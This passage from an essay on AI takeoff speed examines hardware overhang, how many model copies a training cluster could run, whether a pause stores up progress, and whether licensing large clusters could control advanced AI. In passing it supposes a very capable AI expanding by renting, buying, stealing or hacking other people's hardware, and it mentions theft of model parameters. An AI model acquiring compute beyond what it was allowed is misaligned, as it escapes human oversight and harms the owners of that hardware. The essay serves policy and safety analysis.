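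The surplus grows the longer the software takes. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes a version of the hardware argument in which software follows cheap hardware within two decades, rather than the three in Sandberg's summary. With a two-year doubling time, the surplus would be about 1,000-fold after twenty years and about 33,000-fold after thirty.

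Shulman and Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect AI early, followed by growth that is at first no faster than that of hardware. Pessimists should expect AI to arrive late and then very suddenly. They thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff.

However, their reason for expecting a delay also weakens the argument for a sudden takeoff. Sandberg suggested that AI might be held back by a lack of insights that have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for a year would probably achieve less than 1,000 working for ten. If so, a million copies of an AI researcher might not speed things up much. Running each copy faster would speed up the thinking, but not experiments that take a fixed time. The argument for a sudden takeoff therefore assumes that AI researchers would not be limited in the same way as human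 ones.

Bostrom's account of takeoff in *Superintelligence* uses a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because a project can improve its system just by moving it to more machines. If effort doubles while improvement becomes ten times easier, progress is twenty times faster. This speedup lasts only until the project has used up the spare machines it can get. After that, rapid progress would have to come from better software, as in the feedback loop that Forethought describes.

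Limits other than hardware might apply first. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes a list by Sandberg that includes hardware, investment, software complexity, and the time it takes to gather information by experiment. The article rejects the argument that such limits rule out an intelligence explosion.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought a small team's AI might do so by improving itself very quickly. Hanson expected many groups to advance together, because they would trade with each other and copy each other's improvements. An overhang could support either view, since the leading project could buy or rent a great deal of hardware at once, but so could its rivals as soon as they had equivalent software. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argued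 that a single training run could produce a capability nobody had before, and that anyone with the model's weights (its trained parameters) could then run many copies. When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends largely on how long the leader can keep the software to itself.

### If the first systems are expensive

The high counts assume that developers have already made the program efficient. The first version might be so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest cluster in the world. A company that could reach human level a year early by using a thousand times more hardware per copy would probably do it. devrandom also says that a group of weaker models might reach human level together before any single model does. Each such system would need more hardware, leaving less to spare.

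An inefficient first system may only postpone the overhang. Suppose it needs 1,000 times as much computing power to run as an efficient one. If better methods reduce that requirement threefold a year, closing the gap takes a little over six years. At tenfold a year, it takes three. The world would have that long to get used to a small number of expensive systems before they became common, instead of getting millions in a week.

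Byrnes doubts that the first human-level system will use all of the largest cluster. People run far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a university group or a start-up might find a much more efficient algorithm. The group would then presumably try to reach human level with the machines it had, before doing the extra work of spreading the program over a giant cluster and persuading someone to pay for it.

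Byrnes also considers the familiar objection that developers would use up any surplus before their system reached human level. He replies that a smooth takeoff needs some ingredient that improves slowly and allows impressive results but not superhuman ones, and he can't think of one. For large language models, training compute may be such an ingredient, since each larger run has needed more chips, money and electricity. His reply is more convincing for a design that needs little of these.

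### When training takes more hardware than running

The present approach makes some overhang likely because developers need so much hardware for training. devrandom gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. Each chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second when it serves many copies at once, so the cluster could produce 48 million tokens a second, enough to run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each.

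The number of parameters hardly matters to this result. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one, however large the model is. A cluster that trains on *D* tokens in *T* seconds could, with the same efficiency, produce 3*D*/*T* tokens a second afterwards. If each copy needs *s* tokens a second:

copies = 3*D* / (*s* × *T*)

Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If training took ten days, the formula gives 1.3 million copies, close to devrandom's figure. If the same cluster took a hundred days to train a model ten times as large on the same text, it could run only 130,000 copies. One commenter pointed out that developers usually use more text for larger models, which raises the count again.

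The formula probably overestimates how much demanding work the hardware could do. Each copy needs memory for its task, so a chip that can serve fifty short conversations at once may have room for only a few copies reading long reports. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer also does less work per token.

devrandom assumes that a human-level model would have a similar ratio of training to running compute. As partial support, he estimates that a person takes in about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits of data by the age of twenty, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ bits of text for Llama 3, so language models don't seem to need vastly more data than people. But most of the human figure is vision, and much of what a person sees in one second is the same as in the second before.

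Critics mostly accepted the estimate of a million copies but questioned what those copies could do. One pointed out that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 aren't equivalent to a GPT-7, because it is hard to divide a difficult problem and combine the results. Another noted that copies with identical parameters might share the same blind spots, whereas people differ. A third asked why a million more workers would transform AI research when the world already has 8 billion people, most of whom do something else because it pays better.

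devrandom's main answer was that identical copies can share what they learn. If the developer retrains one copy on recent discoveries, perhaps every hour, all the others can receive the update. People have to teach each other slowly. A commenter objected that training a model on one subject tends to make it slightly worse at others, so a million separately trained specialists couldn't simply merge. Another replied that training across thousands of chips already combines updates from many copies of a model, and that specialists could still share updates with others of the same kind.

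The objection about dividing problems seems the most serious. A million copies could check a million chemical compounds at once, but they might be no better than ten at finding a single new idea. The number of copies measures how much labour is available, but extra labour doesn't help with some tasks.

### When training is cheap too

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that language models will never reach superhuman general intelligence, a belief he states without defending, and thinks a more brain-like learning algorithm eventually will. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level version of it. He thinks that once this approach did anything impressive, getting to superhuman AI might take only 0–30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

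One card running at human speed would need twenty years to gain a twenty-year-old's experience. Byrnes expects developers to spread the work over many chips and finish in perhaps two weeks. That would take about 520 cards, which would cost around $1 million at $2,000 each.

| | Language models (devrandom) | Brain-like design (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for training | 24,000 data-centre chips | About 520 gaming cards |
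| Copies this hardware can run | About 1.2 million | About 520 |
| Groups able to train one | A few large companies | Tens of thousands |
| Owners of most of the spare hardware | The developer | Other people |

In Byrnes's scenario, the developer would start with far fewer copies of the AI than in devrandom's. But Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies, so the AI or its developer could expand by renting, buying or stealing other people's hardware. He lists unused opportunities that a very capable AI could exploit, including chips that nobody has yet secured, hacked into or bid up in price. How fast the AI expanded would depend partly on rental markets and computer security, which hardly matter to a company that already has a million copies in its own data centre.

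One objection is that if such a powerful and cheap design existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have had them years earlier, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Such a proof might be short even though nobody has found it. His main evidence is the human brain, which shows that some learning algorithm of this kind works.

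The brain is good evidence that a design exists, but weaker evidence that people will go from an unimpressive version to a superhuman one in two years. Critics replied that incomplete versions should be useful before then and would attract money and researchers, making the change more gradual. Others doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple, or thought that learning to do science, unlike learning to play Go, takes slow and costly experiments. Byrnes answers that a system that learns for itself, without imitating human text, may be worse than existing language models at everything it can do until it is close to human level. If so, few people would pay for the early versions.

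### Whether a pause stores up progress

If late software leads to a sudden takeoff, developing the software early might be safer. Sandberg suggested roughly this in 2010, though he thought removing the software obstacles sooner would be very hard. He also considered slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought takeoff would probably be slower if human-level AI came sooner, because there would be less of a compute overhang. Others have applied the idea to proposals for a pause. If governments banned more capable AI for five years while chips kept improving, developers could start much larger training runs as soon as the ban ended, and several years of progress might arrive at once.

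Some arithmetic suggests that cheaper chips alone would produce a fairly small jump in effective compute after a ban on AI development. Suppose that without a ban, effective compute grows 12-fold a year (fourfold from training compute and threefold from algorithms), or about 250,000-fold in five years. If a five-year ban stopped this growth but computing power per dollar still doubled every two years, the same budget would then buy 5.7 times as much computation, equal to about eight months of the earlier growth. If people also kept improving algorithms at the earlier rate through small experiments, the jump would be about 1,400-fold, or nearly three years' growth. Companies might have larger budgets by then, or have bought more chips to run existing models, but returning to the old trend would take an enormous further increase in effective compute.

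In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside cause stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. He found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the gap. The record then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend, before stalling again. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so a commercially important technology might have used the new engines sooner.

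Heninger also found a pause followed by catch-up in optical cables, but the cause was technical, since the next generation needed three improvements at once. In a follow-up under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he considered interwar navies. The US navy showed something a little like an overhang, but those of the other great powers didn't. The size of a navy also depends more on international tensions than on technology.

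He suggested several reasons such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and often replace it with permanent rules, as happened after scientists paused some genetic experiments in 1974. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that they expect to stay restricted. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so chips would improve more slowly. This last point also works against Altman's argument, since developing AI quickly draws money into chip factories and data centres, adding to the hardware later systems can use.

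A commenter on the AI Impacts version of the post replied that AI may differ from most technologies, where the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. In AI, the commenter argued, the bottleneck may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, Heninger's cases are only weak evidence about AI. They are still a reason not to assume full catch-up by default, and his point about demand applies especially strongly to AI because the industry buys so many of the chips.

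Byrnes gives the argument little weight for a different reason. If a gaming card can run a human-level system, the overhang already exists, and a few more years of better chips would make a bad situation only slightly worse. He would rather have the extra years for safety research.

### Limits on large clusters

Governments could try to control advanced AI by monitoring or restricting large clusters of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. This would work only if dangerous systems need such clusters.

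Suppose a government requires a licence for any cluster faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 data-centre chips. In a hundred days, an unlicensed cluster just below the limit can perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the cluster falls short by a factor of more than 100. But if better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of three to ten each year, then after two to four years the same cluster could train such a system in a hundred days. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, which would gradually extend regulation to ordinary businesses and universities.

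By Byrnes's estimates, the limit would hardly help. The unlicensed cluster could match a brain's first twenty years of computation in less than a day if the work divided neatly among its chips. He thinks governments would benefit only marginally from knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they run. The research that worries him happens in small experiments that people publish freely, and he considers regulating those almost hopeless.

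A limit on training also doesn't control copies of a finished system. If someone stole its parameters, an unlicensed cluster could run about 10,000 copies if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but only three if each needed 3 × 10¹⁷. Protecting the parameters therefore matters much more if the system needs little compute to run.

A small group's AI that could design a pandemic would be dangerous even if much better systems existed elsewhere. One could argue that if a gaming PC can run a human-level system, a giant cluster can run something far more capable, and its responsible owners could defend everyone else. Byrnes doubts that they would, pointing out that clever people and powerful institutions have failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, and that a few have even supported it. Defence may also be harder than attack.

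Limits on clusters look most useful if human-level AI comes from language models or something equally expensive to train. They might also give researchers who can't get a large cluster more reason to look for a design that doesn't need one.
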